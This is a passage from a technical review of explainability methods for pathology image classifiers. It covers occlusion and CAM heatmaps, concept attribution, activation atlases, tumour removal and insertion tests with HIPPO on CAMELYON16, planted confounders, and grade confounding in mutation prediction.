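| Pattern | Points in cancer | Points in benign tissue | Share in cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain of nuclei | 132 | 35 | 79% |
| Small round hole | 57 | 39 | 59% |
| High nuclear density | 48 | 18 | 73% |
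| Larger nucleus with a pale halo | 16 | 15 | 52% |

The other three patterns counted against cancer: two-layered chains of nuclei, chains of nuclei with abundant cytoplasm, and pink areas with few nuclei. All 273 points with these patterns were in benign tissue. Only 13 of the 646 points fitted none of the seven patterns.

The 107 points in benign tissue are the most informative because many were on structures that resemble cancer, such as small blood vessels. These have a round opening and a single ring of nuclei, like a small cancerous gland. A vessel isn't cancer, so the network cannot be responding there to a hidden property that only cancer cells have. It is more likely responding to the arrangement of nuclei that vessels and cancerous glands share. The benign structures rarely determined the result for a whole slide, since the network still ranked every slide with cancer above every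 slide without it.

The patterns also changed with the grade of the cancer, as a pathologist would expect. In the slides with the lowest grade, where cancer still forms separate glands, single chains accounted for 52 of 67 points. In the four slides with the highest grade, where glands have fused or disappeared, single chains accounted for 2 of 29 points, while dense nuclei and nuclei with halos accounted for 19.

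The finding that 98% of points fitted one of the seven patterns is less impressive, because Gallo and colleagues had derived the patterns from the same kind of map. Much of the normal tissue between glands is also pink with few nuclei, so random points would often fit a pattern too. No positive point fell in a benign pattern, and no negative point fell in a cancer pattern. This split is strong evidence if the pathologist named the patterns without seeing the map's colours, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

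Covering pale tissue may itself raise the cancer score, as with the background squares that Sharp-LIME blacked out. This could explain some of the 273 points that counted against cancer, since 162 of them were in pink areas with few nuclei.

Gallo and colleagues catalogued 20 features and found 14 of them in the maps, three indirectly. Three more, including enlarged nucleoli, were too fine for the resolution. Resolution does not explain why the other three (blue mucin, pink secretions and crystalloids inside glands) were missing. These results do not quite support their conclusion that the network uses every feature a pathologist could recognise at this patch size and resolution.

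### Other explanations of the same classifier

The apparent role of the nuclei depends on the explanation method. When Gallo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation, a gradient method, to the same network, the nuclei consistently received negative relevance and the spaces around them positive relevance. Someone using only this method might have concluded that nuclei make the network less likely to predict cancer.

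This method had the best deletion score of all the methods (0.013) but the worst insertion score (0.094, compared with 0.837 for the black-square maps). Changing the spaces around nuclei therefore easily disrupts the network's output, but those spaces do not contain enough evidence to produce it.

In *Beyond Occlusion* (December 2025), Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues looked for a faster replacement for the black squares, using the same prostate slides. A slide with 1,499 patches took 27 minutes with the squares, one minute with the original class-activation map (CAM) and about two minutes with HiResCAM, a gradient-based variant. The CAM methods also did better in a faithfulness test that replaces the most relevant pixels.

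One pathologist, a co-author of the 2023 study, reviewed maps that two methods, CAM and HiResCAM, produced for the same network. He found CAM more sensitive to high nuclear density, and HiResCAM more sensitive to single chains of nuclei and nuclei with halos. HiResCAM also marked many more benign look-alikes. A researcher listing the properties the network relies on would therefore get a different list from each method.

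One possible reason is that the network keeps only the highest value of each feature in the patch. If a chain of nuclei activates a feature at 0.9 in one place and 0.8 in another, only the first affects the output, but CAM marks both almost equally. The gradient is zero at the second place, so HiResCAM should leave it out. Some tissue in a CAM map may therefore have had no effect on the prediction. If this reasoning is right, the look-alikes in the HiResCAM maps could be real responses of the network rather than errors of the method.

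Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM partly because its maps resembled the black-square maps, which they took to be meaningful based on the earlier study. Choosing a method this way favours one that repeats any mistakes in the maps it is meant to replace.

### Naming the features in words

Concept-based methods use pathologists' vocabulary to describe what a model relies on. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) collected 989 terms for visible features, such as "signet ring cell", from the captions of teaching videos. A vision-language model represents each image and term as a list of 768 numbers in the same space.

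The obvious method is to score every term by its similarity to the image, but related terms then all score highly. Suppose the image is at $(1, 0)$, the correct term also at $(1, 0)$ and a related but wrong term at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their similarities to the image are 1 and 0.8. The sparse method instead looks for a few terms that together reproduce the image. If $z$ is the image's list of numbers, the columns of $C$ are the terms and $u_k$ is the weight of term $k$, it minimises

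$$\|Cu - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k u_k \qquad \text{with all } u_k \ge 0$$

The second part penalises every additional weight. In the example, the correct term reproduces the image by itself, so the wrong term gets a weight of zero.

Their method, SCOPE, does this once for the attention-weighted average of a slide's patches. A term's contribution to the prediction is its weight multiplied by the classifier's response to that term. A language model then writes a short description of the class from the terms that contribute most. Lazard and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that a pathologist had curated from the literature for 11 classes, such as lobular breast cancer. A second language model counted the matching claims.

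| How terms are assigned | F1-score |
|---|---|
| Random terms | 0.09 |
| Similarity, all terms | 0.11 |
| Similarity, top 25 terms per patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse, for each patch | 0.47 |
| Sparse, for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

The model that used all similarities classified slides well, with an AUC of at least 0.89 on six of seven tasks, but its descriptions were no better than random terms. A classifier that uses only named concepts can therefore be accurate even when the names are wrong. Sun and colleagues had also used similarities, but with a small vocabulary chosen for each task, so this result may not apply to their model.

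The results also depended on the vision-language model. The classifiers had AUCs above 0.86 with all three models tested, but their F1-scores were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22. The classifiers may have used different features, or two of the models may have been worse at linking features to words. Lazard and colleagues found an example of the second problem even in the best model, which places "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", a type of abnormal skin cell, at almost the same point in its embedding space.

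The F1-score can't show which nuclear property a classifier uses. The judging model is instructed to be generous and to accept "nuclear enlargement", a property of each nucleus, as a match for "nuclear pleomorphism", which is variation between nuclei. The model's scores correlated at 0.87 with those of a pathologist who followed the same protocol, but both compared the description with the textbook, so their scores measure how plausible the description is.

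### Showing pathologists what a network has learnt

Another approach is to generate images from the network and ask pathologists what they see. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, did this for classifiers built on the foundation model UNI. For a class visualisation, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to maximise the score for one class. For an activation atlas, they recorded the network's internal response to every training patch, grouped similar responses, and generated an image to match each group's average response.

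Four pathologists labelled the images independently. Agreement is given as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people:

| Images | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real patches | Nine colorectal tissues | 0.75 |
| Class visualisations | Nine colorectal tissues | 0.31 |
| Atlas | Nine colorectal tissues | 0.58 |
| Atlas, five cancers | Broad groups | 0.82 |
| Atlas, five cancers | Subclasses | 0.59 |
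| Atlas, eleven cancers | Broad groups | 0.37 |
| Atlas, eleven cancers | Subclasses | 0.11 |

The fall in agreement from 0.82 to 0.11 reflects both more types of cancer and finer labels. With eleven cancers, agreement was only 0.37 even for the broad groups. In the set of five, the subclass labels add only the distinction between colon and rectal cancer, which look much alike.

The classifier for eleven cancers correctly classified 86% of real patches, so it had learnt distinctions that the pathologists could not consistently recognise in the atlas. It may have used features they do not know. But the atlas images are averages and may have lost the relevant detail, and agreement on real patches was also lower for subclasses. Gustav and colleagues state that the images are not causal explanations of the classifier's decisions. High agreement would not prove that the images explain those decisions,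 since four pathologists can recognise a gland in an image that shows only part of what the network uses.

### What makes a feature clinically meaningful

Most of these studies treat a feature as meaningful if pathologists already use it. Established vocabularies make this criterion easy to apply. *PathGeneLink* (2026), for example, lists 33 tissue features with grades, such as low, moderate and marked nuclear pleomorphism. But pathologists' use of a feature is a proxy for its clinical relevance. *Second-order spatial analysis of shapes of tumor cell nuclei* (2025) notes that nuclear irregularity predicts how a cancer progresses and responds to treatment. *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) cites an association in breast cancer between nuclear measurements and two proteins that guide treatment, the oestrogen receptor and HER2.

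A better definition is that a feature is clinically meaningful for a task if people or instruments can measure it consistently, it helps to predict the diagnosis, outcome or treatment response in new patients, and it does so because of the disease rather than how the samples were collected or prepared. Nuclear size can meet all three conditions. A hospital's stain does not meet the last, even if it predicts the label well in one dataset. Even familiar features do not always meet the first, because manual grading of nuclei is subjective and pathologists often disagree.

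As with lymphocytes, whether a feature meets the definition depends on the task. Tumour grade, for instance, can help predict a mutation without being an effect of it. A feature can meet the definition even if pathologists do not know of it or a particular model does not use it.

A useful feature that pathologists don't know would do badly in most of these tests. The separability score covers only five chosen properties of nuclei, so a model that relied on the direction of collagen fibres could score poorly, and the correlation with pathologists' rankings would lower its score further. In the prostate study, such a feature could appear only among the 13 unclassified points. Concept attribution cannot name a feature that has no term in its vocabulary. When Lazard and colleagues added missing terms from the reference descriptions to their vocabulary, the F1-score rose by 5 points on average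 and by 22 for liver cell cancer. Nobody could have added terms for a feature that no one has described. Even if the method described a new feature correctly, the judge would count it as an error because the reference does not mention it.

Tests that remove or alter tissue do not have this bias, because they measure the effect on the model's output whether or not the feature has a name. They can show that a model uses an unknown feature, but not that the feature is meaningful. To establish that, Lazard and colleagues suggest having experts grade the proposed feature in new patients, then testing whether the grades are associated with the class. Their 34 descriptions, from 26 molecular prediction tasks, have not yet been tested this way. The description for HPV-positive head and neck cancer includes dense lymphocytes and dark, basal-like cells, which agree with earlier findings. It also includes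 surface crusting and a resemblance to basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer), which those studies had not established.

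## Removing and inserting tumour tissue to test reliance

When a classifier works on a bag of patches, researchers can test directly whether it relies on tumour tissue. They remove the patches that pathologists marked as tumour from a slide, or add them to a healthy slide, and run the model again. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIPPO, a toolkit for these experiments. The paper's latest version, from December 2025, reports tests of six detectors of breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, along with models that predict survival and a gene mutation.

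### Necessity and sufficiency

Marked tissue is necessary for a prediction if the prediction falls when the tissue is gone. It is sufficient if the tissue produces the prediction without the rest of the slide. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, give exact definitions. Let $f(X)$ be the model's output for the whole bag $X$, and let $S$ be a set of patches from that bag. With thresholds $\delta_s$ and $\delta_n$ that the experimenter chooses,

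$$S \text{ is sufficient if } |f(S) - f(X)| \le \delta_s, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } |f(X \setminus S) - f(X)| \ge \delta_n$$

If a slide contains two metastases, each large enough to detect, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also test sufficiency by adding $S$ to the bag $Q$ of a healthy slide and measuring $f(Q \cup S) - f(Q)$. Single and One Removed, the methods from the colon experiments, are single-patch versions of these tests.

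Removing a set of patches $R$ from an attention model only rescales the attention weights of the others:

$$a'_k = \frac{a_k}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

If the removed patches held 60% of the attention, the attention weight of each remaining patch grows by a factor of 2.5. Their embeddings stay the same, because the encoder (the network that turns a patch into a list of numbers) processes each patch separately. Covering tissue with a grey or black box, by contrast, gives the encoder an image unlike any tissue. For breast MRI, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* preferred attention masking, which makes a transformer ignore a region instead of processing a substitute.

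Removing tumour tissue still changes the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue in a slide, which matters if the model averages over patches. In a made-up example, a slide has 10,000 healthy patches, and each tumour patch gets 1,000 times as much attention as a healthy one. The evidence is +5 for a tumour patch and −1 for a healthy one.

| Tumour patches | Share of attention on tumour | Probability of cancer |
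|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The model misses a single tumour patch. If the slide had only 4,000 healthy patches, the same tumour patch would receive 20% of the attention and the probability would be 0.55, so the model would detect it. Whether a piece of tumour is sufficient for detection therefore depends on how much other tissue is on the slide.

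### Six detectors with and without the tumour

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained six attention models on CAMELYON16 to detect metastases, each with a different pathology encoder. The test set has 80 normal slides and 49 with metastases. Of the 49, 22 have macrometastases (larger than 2 mm) and 27 have only smaller micrometastases. A slide contains about 10,000 patches, each 128 microns wide, but half of the slides with metastases have 102 or fewer patches that touch the tumour outline.

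The necessity test removed every patch that touched the outline. The sufficiency tests either kept only those patches or added them to each normal slide, which gave 3,920 combinations. The table gives the share of slides that each model classified as positive, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

| Encoder | Normal slides | Tumour slides | Tumour slides after removal | Tumour tissue only | Tumour added to normal slides |
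|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0% | 100% | 27% | 98% | 98% |
| Virchow2 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 96% | 92% |
| Phikon | 5% | 96% | 14% | 98% | 95% |
| REMEDIS | 0% | 90% | not reported | 92% | 86% |
| CTransPath | 9% | 86% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
| RetCCL | 8% | 61% | 12% | 82% | 63% |

The UNI model classified every test slide correctly, but it still called 13 of the 49 tumour slides positive after all the marked tumour was removed. Nine of the 13 had contained macrometastases. The CTransPath model was much less accurate, but after removal it called about as many slides positive as it did among normal slides, as expected if it relied on the tumour.

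The removal column makes models that miss many tumours look better than they are, because a slide that was already negative usually stays negative. Before removal, RetCCL missed the tumour in 19 of the 49 slides. If none of those 19 became positive after removal, 6 of its 30 correct detections, or 20%, did not need the marked tissue. The figure for UNI is 27%, so the gap between the two models is smaller than in the table.

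Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained each model five times and analysed only the run that did best on the test set. UNI's perfect accuracy therefore slightly overstates its typical accuracy, which averaged 98% across runs, and some differences between encoders may come from variation between training runs.

All the models except UNI detected more tumours when the healthy tissue was removed, as expected from the averaging example. UNI missed one micrometastasis that it had detected in the whole slide, so the surrounding tissue must have contributed to the correct answer in that case.

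### How small a tumour the models detect

To test whether models could detect small tumours, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a single tumour patch to each of the 80 normal slides. The REMEDIS, Phikon and RetCCL models detected it every time. UNI missed it in 33 slides, CTransPath in 28 and Virchow2 in 24.

The researchers treat UNI's failures as a warning that a model can test well and still miss small tumours. But all 80 slides received the same patch, so the experiment shows how the models respond to that patch, not to small tumours in general. RetCCL detected the patch every time, but when the researchers added micrometastases to normal slides, it found only 40% of them, while UNI found 96%.

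A better test added 1 to 64 randomly chosen tumour patches. Sensitivity rose with the amount of tumour, and for most models it levelled off at about 16 patches, or 0.26 square millimetres. UNI was the most sensitive model in this test.

The researchers also searched for the largest tumour area that a model would miss. Starting from a slide with its tumour removed, they repeatedly added whichever tumour patch gave the lowest probability of cancer, and stopped when the model classified the slide as positive. In some cases, they could add up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, about 90 patches, without a detection. This is a worst case, because the search chose each patch to keep the probability low. Still, most of these patches looked much like the ones that triggered a detection, though some also contained fat.

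### Changing the tissue around the tumour

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues suspected that the UNI model responds to changes that a metastasis causes in nearby tissue. When they removed only the tumour, 27% of slides stayed positive. This fell to 20% when they also removed a margin of 128 microns around the tumour, and to 12% with a margin of 1,024 microns. They then cut rings of tissue from around each tumour and added them to the normal slides. With rings 1,024 microns wide, the average result across the normal slides was positive for 10 of the 49 tumours with UNI and 5 with Phikon. When the rings started 256 microns outside the tumour outline, the numbers were 7 and 5.

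These results are good evidence that the two models can respond to tissue outside the outlines. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also added pieces of the same size from other normal slides as a control.

Fat had the opposite effect in one slide. The CTransPath model missed a metastasis there, with its attention concentrated on fat, but detected the tumour when the researchers removed the fat. They then added the same fat to the other tumour slides. RetCCL missed 5 of the 30 tumours it had previously detected. The other four models tested had each detected between 42 and 48, and each missed only one or two of these after the fat was added.

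The fat explains the one error well but rarely causes others. Removing healthy tissue generally raised sensitivity, so this test also needs a control that removes an equal amount of another tissue.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested two survival models, one for breast cancer and one for melanoma, by changing the number of patches with tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes. Pathologists associate these cells with a better outlook. Adding such patches from low-risk slides to high-risk ones lowered the average predicted risk from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. These drops fit the known biology, but patches from low-risk slides may also differ in stain or tumour type, and the team did not add lymphocyte-free patches from the same slides for comparison.

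Another experiment suggests that it matters whether the added tissue comes from other patients. Copying each melanoma slide's own lymphocyte patches 100 times, which adds no tissue from other patients, lowered predicted risk by only 21%, compared with 59% for adding patches from low-risk slides. Some of the gap could also arise because high-risk slides have few lymphocyte patches to copy.

### High attention with little or opposite effect

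In the survival models, the patches with the most attention often lowered the predicted risk for high-risk slides. Removing the top 1% of patches by attention raised the predicted risk in 30 of the 67 melanoma slides and 102 of the 256 breast slides in this group.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues compared attention with a search that repeatedly removes whichever patch changes the output most in a chosen direction. The patches the search found always had the expected effect on risk, which is unsurprising because it selects patches by the same effect that the comparison measures.

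The comparison is more useful for finding the cause of errors. A model missed an IDH gene mutation in 38 brain tumour slides. Removing the 20% of patches with the most attention corrected 16% of these errors, while removing the 20% that the search found corrected 76%. The two sets typically shared 70% of their patches, so two heatmaps can look alike and still differ in the patches that determine the result.

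Attention scores give some indication of which tissue influences a model. In *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026), removing the 10% of patches with the highest scores lowered the AUC on CAMELYON16 from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing the same number at random lowered it only to 0.961. Tumour usually makes up far less than 10% of these slides, so an AUC of 0.835 means either that some tumour patches were not among the top 10% or that other tissue also helps the model.

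A small effect after removal can also mean that other patches make up for the missing ones. In 73% of the breast slides they searched, Li and Su found at least two separate sets of eight patches that each preserved the model's prediction. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026), deleting the 256 highest-ranked patches from lung cancer slides changed one transformer model's output by only 0.001 and another model's by 0.090. According to the paper, when such a deletion raises the probability of the correct class, the usual reason is saturation, where plenty of evidence remains, or a noisy ranking. Either could also explain a change close to zero. Testing whether the 256 patches alone are sufficient for the prediction would help distinguish the two explanations.

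### Planted confounders and attention maps

In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (2024), Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues at the drug company Roche tested whether attention maps reveal a confounder that the researchers had planted. They altered patches of 256 by 256 pixels in the CAMELYON16 slides with metastases and left the normal slides unchanged. The alterations were the words "Clever Hans" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues), a blur, and a red pen line. In one series they altered a varying share of the patches in every metastatic slide, and in the other they altered half of the patches in a varying share of those slides.

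They then ran each model on the test slides with and without the alteration, and examined the attention maps only where the prediction changed. For each of these slides, they took the 20% of patches with the most attention and compared two shares:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{altered patches in the top 20\%}}{\text{all patches in the top 20\%}}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{altered patches in the slide}}{\text{all patches in the slide}}$$

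The main score, confounder robustness, is the share of slides in which precision is higher than prevalence. A second score measures the correlation between the attention weights with and without the alteration.

Classification generally improved as the number of altered patches grew, so the models were using the confounder. Attention also moved towards the altered patches. When only a few slides contained the confounder, the score rose much more for the text than for the blur or the pen line. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that attention maps generally highlight the relevant regions but depend on the type and amount of the confounder.

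Their score is too lenient to support much more than that. In their bags of 1,024 patches, the top 20% is 205 patches. If half of the bag is altered, 103 altered patches among those 205 count as a success, and a random ranking achieves this half the time. The chance baseline is therefore about 0.5, not 0. The printed formula also fails when every patch is altered, because precision and prevalence are then both 1 and the score is 0, although the paper gives 1 as the ideal value.

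Kaczmarzyk and colleagues planted a confounder by adding a blue square, 768 microns wide, to every normal slide to imitate a pathologist's pen mark. A model trained on these slides classified the test set perfectly. In a slide with cancer, its attention was high on the tumour, so attention did not reveal the confounder. But removing all the tumour did not change any of the 49 positive predictions, because the model had learnt to call a slide positive if it had no blue square.

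The two experiments' results are compatible. In the Roche study, as in the earlier experiment with a coloured corner mark, the confounder was in the images that the researchers examined for signs of cancer. In the blue-square experiment, the clue to cancer was the square's absence, so a heatmap of a cancer slide could not highlight the square. A heatmap of a normal slide might have revealed it.

Removing patches one at a time was a less reliable way to find the blue-square shortcut. In one slide, the largest effect of removing any single patch was 0.733 for a normally trained model and 0.004 for the model with the shortcut. In another, the values were 0.008 and 0.007. The second slide has at least 125 tumour patches, so removing one makes little difference even to a model that relies on tumour.

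Albuquerque and colleagues also tried to test a real feature, variation in nuclear size. They removed patches with an average nuclear area above 470 (the paper gives no unit) from the metastatic slides. This threshold brought the slides' variation in nuclear size closest to that of the normal slides. Models trained and tested on the reduced slides did worse than models given slides with the same number of patches removed at random.

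This shows that patches with large nuclei carry useful information, but it does not show that the useful information is nuclear size. In a lymph node, these patches are likely to contain the tumour, so removing them also removes its colour, texture and arrangement. Because the researchers trained new models each time, the fall in AUC does not show what the original model relied on.

### Explanations as claims that can fail

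Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heatmap is a measurement, not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a verbal description that predicts the model's output on new images. A good one must be open to criticism, hard to vary without losing its predictive power, and independent of its proposer's authority. "Adding lymphocytes to the patch lowers the score" is a better claim by this standard than "the model looks at the tumour", which is too vague to be shown wrong.

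Earlier analyses of a published model that predicts risk in colorectal cancer had suggested that the model gives high scores to aggressive tumour and to tumour invading fat, and low scores to well-organised tissue and immune cells. To test this, researchers used a slide viewer connected to the model. They moved a window about 255 microns wide across the tissue in small steps, so that one more feature gradually came into view, and watched the score.

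| Feature entering the window | Expected change in risk | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Lower | Higher |
| Lymphocytes | Lower | Higher |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Higher | Higher |

Glands elsewhere often received high scores too, so that part of the explanation seems to be wrong. The lymphocyte result is less clear, because many other areas with lymphocytes did receive low scores. One counterexample shows that lymphocytes don't always lower the score, but they may still usually do so. The result for fat was highly consistent.

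A sliding window shows the model only real tissue, which is an advantage over covering nuclei with black. But as new tissue enters on one side, other tissue leaves on the opposite side. If the score rises as glands come into view, the loss of connective tissue at the opposite edge could partly explain the rise. Comparing several places where the same feature enters but different tissue leaves would reduce this problem.

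Schirris and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to compare whole explanations. GPT-4o described each of 132 patches from 15 slides, then used the description and an explanation to predict whether the risk model had given a high or low score. The table gives the AUC of these predictions for all patches and for the 29 with the most extreme scores.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All patches | Extreme scores |
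|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lymphocytes raise the score, tumour lowers it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises the score, lymphocytes lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Detailed explanation from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test separates sensible explanations from absurd or reversed ones, but it could not show that the detailed explanation was better than a single sentence about tumour and lymphocytes. Either the extra detail does not describe the model being explained, or GPT-4o could not recognise the details in the patches. Schirris and colleagues expected stronger models than GPT-4o to recognise them better. The test needs no labels from pathologists, so it would be easy to repeat with a current model.

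### Tumour that nobody marked

The removal test assumes that the outlines contain all the tumour. Suppose the made-up slide has ten tumour patches but pathologists marked only six. Removing those six leaves four, and the probability of cancer falls from 0.88 to 0.67. The model still classifies the slide as positive, so the marked tumour looks unnecessary even though the model relies entirely on tumour. Unmarked tumour can also end up in a ring of supposedly healthy tissue and make the ring look sufficient for a positive classification.

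CAMELYON16 has better tumour outlines than most datasets. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) report in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* that a technician and a doctoral student drew the outlines using a second stain that makes tumour cells easier to see, and that a breast pathologist checked them. But 15 slides may contain unmarked metastases. Some slides hold two consecutive sections of the same lymph node, and the annotators outlined the tumour in only one of them.

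Few of these known gaps affect the HIPPO results, which come from the test set. *CAMELYON16 dataset* (Bandi) describes a later release that completes the outlines of one test slide. A gap in that slide could explain at most one of the 13 slides that stayed positive with UNI.

Other gaps may have gone undocumented. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, had pathologists re-examine CAMELYON16 and its successor, CAMELYON17. They report that many outlines were inaccurate and some slides had none, and they released corrected versions. Repeating the removal test with the new outlines would show how many of the 13 slides stay positive.

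The differences between encoders suggest that missing outlines don't fully explain UNI's result. All six models had the same outlines, yet the Virchow2 and CTransPath models each stayed positive on only four slides. This is not conclusive, because UNI was also the most sensitive to small amounts of tumour and could have detected remnants that the others missed.

The sufficiency tests depend less on whether all the tumour was outlined. If inserting only the marked patches into a healthy slide makes the classifier label it positive, unmarked tumour in the original slide cannot be the reason.

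### From patches to nuclei

Even with perfect outlines, HIPPO cannot show which nuclei in a patch matter. A patch 128 microns wide holds about 170 nuclei at the density of Adjadj and colleagues' annotated regions. Removing the patch removes cancer cells, lymphocytes and connective tissue together, and patches at the edge of the outline may be mostly healthy tissue. A model that relied on lymphocytes inside the metastasis could pass both the necessity and sufficiency tests.

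The survival experiments have the same limitation. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues counted a patch as containing tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes if it had more than 20 cells, including more than 10 immune cells and more than 5 tumour cells. Adding or removing these patches therefore also changed the number of tumour cells.

HIPPO's developers acknowledge that it works only at the level of patches, and they suggest measuring the nuclei in the patches it identifies. Those measurements would show what influential patches contain, but not which of those contents influenced the model. To find out, an experimenter could replace only the cancer nuclei in those patches with realistic tissue, run the altered patches through the encoder again and return them to the bag of patches. Repeating this with only the lymphocytes replaced would provide a comparison.

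## Accurate mutation and biomarker predictions from other features

Replacing only the cancer nuclei in a slide could show that a tumour detector relies on cancer cells. The same experiment would show much less about a model that predicts a gene mutation, because tumours with and without the mutation both contain cancer cells. The model may respond to a change the mutation causes in those cells, or to another feature that mutated tumours tend to share.

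Pathologists cannot settle this by marking the decisive cells. Couture (2022) explains in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* that laboratories usually report a mutation only for the whole patient, and that a pathologist typically cannot tell which parts of the tumour are associated with it. Researchers can therefore compare a heatmap with the outline of the tumour, but not with the regions associated with the mutation. Many models have this limitation. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* covers 110 studies published up to March 2026 on cancers of the digestive tract, liver and bile ducts alone.

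### How a model that reads only the grade can score well

A tumour's grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal it looks. Suppose that 100 patients have a mutation and 100 do not, and that the mutation is more common in high-grade tumours:

| | High grade | Low grade |
|---|---|---|
| With the mutation | 80 | 20 |
| Without the mutation | 20 | 80 |

If 80% of tumours with a mutation are high-grade and 80% of those without it are low-grade, a model that scores every high-grade tumour 0.9 and every low-grade tumour 0.1 has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Because the model gives only two scores, its AUC is the mean of these figures, 0.80. Among the high-grade tumours alone, every score is the same, so the AUC is 0.5.

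Now suppose the model can also recognise the mutation itself to some extent. There are 10,000 ways to pair a patient who has the mutation with one who does not. In 6,400 of these pairs only the mutated tumour is high-grade, in 400 only the other one is, and in 3,200 the grades are equal. If the model always ranks high-grade tumours above low-grade ones, and $w$ is its AUC among tumours of the same grade, then

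$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = 0.64 + 0.32\,w$$

Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the overall AUC only from 0.80 to 0.86, so the overall AUC is a poor guide to whether the model has learnt anything about the mutation beyond the grade.

Many published accuracies are low enough that a single feature associated with the mutation or biomarker could produce them. In *Spatial Transcriptomics-Guided Alignment Enhances Molecular Profiling in Pathology Foundation Model* (2026), the best model predicted mutations of the gene PIK3CA in breast cancer with an AUC of 0.70 in an outside cohort. A feature present in 70% of mutated tumours and 30% of the others would give the same AUC.

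### Holding the grade fixed

Dawood and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, tested for this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first used odds ratios and Fisher's exact test to find markers that occur together, or exclude each other, more often than chance would explain. They then grouped the patients by the related marker, by tumour grade or by mutation burden (the number of mutations in a tumour's DNA), and computed the model's AUC within each group. They also used permutation tests, which repeat a calculation on shuffled data to find how large a difference chance would produce.

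The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes the test's standard as an "ideal" model, which predicts a marker only from that marker's own effects on the tissue. Such a model should keep most of its accuracy when the related variable is held fixed.

In their published replies to reviewers, Dawood and colleagues give an example from endometrial cancer, where they predicted mutations of the gene TP53. They trained two models on features from TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. One predicted TP53 alone and the other predicted several markers at once. TCGA, The Cancer Genome Atlas, supplied the training data, and CPTAC is a separate collection. The values are AUCs:

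| Model | TCGA, all patients | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all patients | CPTAC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several markers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Within TCGA, holding the grade fixed lowers the two models' scores by 0.06 and 0.09. The remaining 0.77 is well above 0.5, so both models had learnt something besides the grade category, though not necessarily an effect of TP53.

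Moving to CPTAC lowers the score more. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to a different association between grade and TP53 in that cohort. That could explain the fall among all patients, but not the fall from 0.77 to 0.53 among high-grade tumours, where a model that used only the grade category would score 0.5 in both cohorts. Another of their TP53 models fell from 0.70 to 0.36 in the same high-grade comparison, so in CPTAC it usually ranked tumours without the mutation above tumours with it. Some other feature associated with TP53 probably changed as well, unless the high-grade group in CPTAC was so small that chance had a large effect.

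Performance can also fall on outside patients for reasons unrelated to confounding. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists differences in staining, scanners and tissue processing. It also warns that laboratories define the same marker with different tests, which do not always agree.

In breast cancer, the AUC for TP53 was 0.84 across all patients and about 0.73 among patients with tumours of the same grade. Here Dawood and colleagues trained a new model for each grade, so each model had fewer patients to learn from, which may account for part of the drop. They also checked whether the patients' race could explain such differences by repeating the analysis in 717 White patients. The pattern persisted, with an AUC for the oestrogen receptor of 0.85 in the whole group and 0.66 in grade 1 tumours.

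The pattern also appeared in an attention model, a graph model and both kinds of TITAN model, so it is unlikely to be specific to one design. According to the University of Warwick's March 2026 statement on the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models reached just over 80% accuracy on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone. Pathologists already record the grade, so on those tasks the models improved accuracy by about five percentage points over information that was already available.

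The stratified test directly measures how much the model's score adds for someone who already knows the grade. A lower AUC within grades does not prove that the model uses something unrelated to the mutation. If losing a working TP53 gene helps make a tumour high-grade, the grade is one visible effect of the mutation, and holding it fixed removes part of the real signal.

### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

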